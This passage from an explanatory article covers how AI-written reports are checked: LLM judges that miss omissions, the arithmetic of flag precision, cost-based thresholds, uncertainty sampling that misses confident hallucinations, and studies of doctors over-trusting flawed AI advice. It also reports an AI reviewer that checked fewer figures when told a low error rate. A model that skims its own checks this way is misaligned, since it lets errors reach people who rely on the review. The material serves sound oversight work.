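A flag can also point out an omission. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested model judges on AI-written notes of medical consultations. When asked whether anything was missing, the judges did little better than chance. They improved when they first listed the facts established in the consultation, then looked for each one in the note. One system built this way also names the missing fact. Of the real notes with a known omission that it flagged, three quarters had a flag naming the right fact. For a glucose summary,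 a nurse can act on a flag such as "Lowest reading, 48 at 3 a.m., does not appear."

### The arithmetic of flags

Suppose a checker catches 80% of unsupported statements and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The table shows the results for 1,000 statements when 10% of them are unsupported and when 1% are.

| | 10% unsupported | 1% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | 100 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 8 |
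| Wrong flags | 90 | 99 |
| All flags | 170 | 107 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 7% |
| Unsupported statements that pass | 20 | 2 |

The checker is equally good in both columns, but in the second a reviewer has to open 13 flags to find one real error. If a firm switches to a more accurate model, its old checker will therefore seem to have got worse. Catching more errors would hardly raise the share of flags that are right. Wrongly flagging only 1% of supported statements, instead of 10%, would leave about 18 flags, 45% of them right.

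Real checkers can be much weaker than this. The system that names missing facts caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that followed the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If 100 notes in 1,000 had an omission, the prompt would raise about 93 flags, of which 40% would be correct, and would miss 63 of the notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues also found that no threshold set on their test notes worked on notes from commercial products, so a hospital has to measure both rates on its own reports.

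### What a miss and a false flag cost

Most checkers can be made more or less sensitive. If a checker gives a probability p that a statement is unsupported, flagging the statement is worthwhile when the expected cost of letting it pass is higher than the expected cost of a false flag:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false flag

This gives a threshold of:

p = cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

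A single trading report can need two thresholds for flagging statements. A false flag might take an analyst five minutes, or about $10. If an error in a background paragraph costs $190 on average, the threshold is 10 / (10 + 190), or 5%. If a trader will use the statement "volatility was stable" to size a $10 million position, an error might cost $9,990, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%.

Suppose a hospital's software pages a nurse whenever a model's overnight summary may have missed a dangerous glucose reading. The hospital might judge one miss to be as bad as 999 needless pages, which again gives 0.1%. But the formula gives every false page the same weight, and nurses who receive dozens a night may respond more slowly to a real one. It would be better for a program to page the nurse whenever a reading crosses the doctor's limit, and to put doubtful wording on a list for the morning.

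The same reasoning shows when a person can stop checking altogether. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives the error rate below which checking costs more than it saves:

error rate = time to find an error / (time lost to a missed error − time to repair it)

If checking a draft for errors takes five minutes on average, repairing an error takes ten, and missing one wastes ten hours, review saves time when more than 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. Few reports will have a rate below that. If 1% of statements are unsupported and the errors fall at random, 18% of reports with 20 statements contain at least one. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

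### Flagging from the model's uncertainty

Some software flags statements without consulting the data. It asks the model the same question several times and marks the parts of the answer that vary. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes one such method, which measures the variation by entropy:

entropy = −Σ share × log₂(share)

Suppose a model is asked five times which week had the peak heart rate, and it answers 8, 8, 12, 8 and 11. Week 8 has a 0.6 share of the answers and weeks 11 and 12 have 0.2 each, so the entropy is 1.37 bits, compared with zero if all five answers were the same.

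The method needs no extra training, but random variation between answers can make it flag correct text. Like any repeated sampling, it also misses false claims that the model makes every time. *SpanUQ* (2026), which instead estimates uncertainty from a model's internal states, notes that uncertainty measures based on consistency are lowest for these confident hallucinations.

*SpanUQ* also warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked. Reviewers can therefore use uncertainty to decide which statements to check first, but low uncertainty is no reason to skip the check.

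### A detector for numbers that don't fit together

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models* tests models that fill in missing or future values of a series. It focuses mainly on relational hallucination, in which the generated values break a rule that connects the variables. For example, one series might be the difference between two customers' electricity use. If the customers used 50 and 30 units, its value must be 20, so a model that fills in 35 is off by 15.

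The detector is a diffusion model, a network trained here to remove noise from series of the same kind. Software adds a little noise to the completed series, uses the network to remove it, and scores how much the result differs from the completed series. Values that obey the rule come back almost unchanged. Scores below the median for the training data count as low, and scores in the top quarter count as high.

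The researchers tested it on five datasets for which they knew the rule. For two existing models, MOMENT and TIMER, the true errors in the low and high groups hardly overlapped on four datasets and overlapped by 4–9% on the fifth. TIMER's errors averaged 59.5% of those from always filling in the average, and MOMENT's averaged 44.6%. On forecasts alone, the figures were about 28% for TIMER and 18% for MOMENT. Generating several answers and keeping the one with the best score cut the error by about 25% on average across all tests of the two models, and by up to 47.7%.

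Little of this applies to written analysis. The detector scores numbers, so it can't assess a causal claim such as "because of weak earnings", and each field needs its own trained network. The detector could still screen a forecast before a language model describes it.

The underlying idea is easier to reuse, because many figures in a report must be consistent with each other. A heart rate of 75 beats per minute and an average interval of one second between beats can't both be right. A short program can check for this without a diffusion model, but it will miss false figures that agree.

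### How often people catch the errors

Human review helps only if the reviewer finds the error. The best experiments on this concern medical messages and diagnoses, not written accounts of time series. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI drafts of replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four. According to epocrates, doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 90% of the doctors had called the drafts trustworthy.

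Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who got the original advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 points. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the drop on the flawed ones was about 23 points.

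Advice can still help on balance. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), six cardiologists looked for heart-muscle disease in ECGs, first alone and then with the output of a specialized AI model. Of 2,418 decisions, 317 changed from wrong to right and 100 from right to wrong. Accuracy rose from 64.6% to about 74%, but the AI model alone scored 82.9%. The cardiologists therefore rejected much correct advice and accepted some wrong advice.

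Human review has also worked well for medical notes. *For the record*, a review of medical note-taking software, cites a fall in clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8% after people edited them. Time-series analysis may be harder to check this way, because a reviewer who was in the room may remember what the patient said but won't remember a month of glucose readings.

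There is less evidence on data analysts. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes earlier research by Gu and colleagues on how 22 analysts verified AI-made analyses. Those comfortable with code read the code, while others relied on written explanations or the original data. A trading desk should therefore check that whoever signs off a report can read the code that produced it.

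Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of those cells, and a majority vote of seven students did worse. In the earlier example, if a reviewer missed half of the eight real errors among the 107 flags, six of the original ten would reach the reader, including the two that were never flagged.

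In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed in images with known answers and told people how they had done. People missed fewer cancerous cells when 50% of the known-answer images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. A firm could similarly add known errors to the review queue and tell reviewers which ones they missed.

The error rate reviewers expect from a model probably also affects how much they check. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs of nine figures each against company filings. When told the true error rate of the model that drafted the briefs, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told a rate one-tenth as high, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The reviewer was a language model with explicit costs in its prompt, so the size of the effect may differ for people.

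### Whether visible evidence helps

Highlighting the evidence behind an answer can make errors harder to catch. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some saw answers with the key facts highlighted, and others saw the same answers without highlights.

| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
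| Correct answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

By these figures, highlights improve overall accuracy if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. But with highlights, people accept 45% of the wrong answers instead of 28%, which matters more to someone looking for errors.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar pattern with citations. Forty-six doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These groups are small, and the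 doctors rated the sources after seeing the model's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated its sources more generously.

Reviewers may do better when they can see the original data. In *Interpretable Multimodal Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis via Structured Clinical Knowledge Alignment* (2025), two doctors saw each full ECG beside a list of possible signs, without the model's prediction. Their accuracy was 86.2% when the model was right and 87.3% when it was wrong. This is weak evidence because there were only two doctors. Their specificity (how well they ruled a rhythm out) also fell from 61.6% to 47.8% when the model was wrong.

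Hiding the model's answer can make reviewers less accurate when the model is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 points on questions the model got right and had no clear effect on the others. People who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answer showed no such pattern, but they scored 25 points lower on the questions the model got right than people who saw the top two answers.

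The wording of a prompt to reviewers can also affect how many errors they miss. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think before accepting AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People missed the fewest errors with prompts about the plan's assumptions and the most with "what if" questions.

For a time series, reviewers can start with the list of expected facts described earlier. Opening a flag should show them the original readings and the calculation side by side, not an extract that the model selected.

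Someone should also check a random sample of the statements without flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-assistance payments with a detector that caught 60% of detectable errors. In the simulation, 17 jurisdictions met their error target when reviewers checked only flagged cases, and 25 met it when they also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. With a perfect detector but no reviews of unflagged cases, 21 met it. In the earlier example with 170 flags, 20 unsupported statements remain among the 830 without flags, and a random sample of 50 has about a 70% chance of including at least one.

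### A checklist for judging the check

Someone who did not do the checking can ask for the records behind these questions. A missing record counts as a "no".

1. Which file, period and format did the model receive, and how many readings were missing?
2. Did anyone swap in a different series, and did the answers change to match it?
3. Does every important claim have a label and a calculation run on the original data?
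4. Did someone list the facts the report should contain before reading it?
5. Did each reported pattern beat a suitable null model, after a correction for every pattern tried?
6. Does each causal claim have a comparison that the cause did not affect, and did the reviewer consider rival explanations?
7. If a model did the checking, what shares of true and false statements did it flag on reports of this kind?
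8. Did a qualified person see the original data, and what did that person change?
9. How many statements without flags did someone check, and how many of those were wrong?
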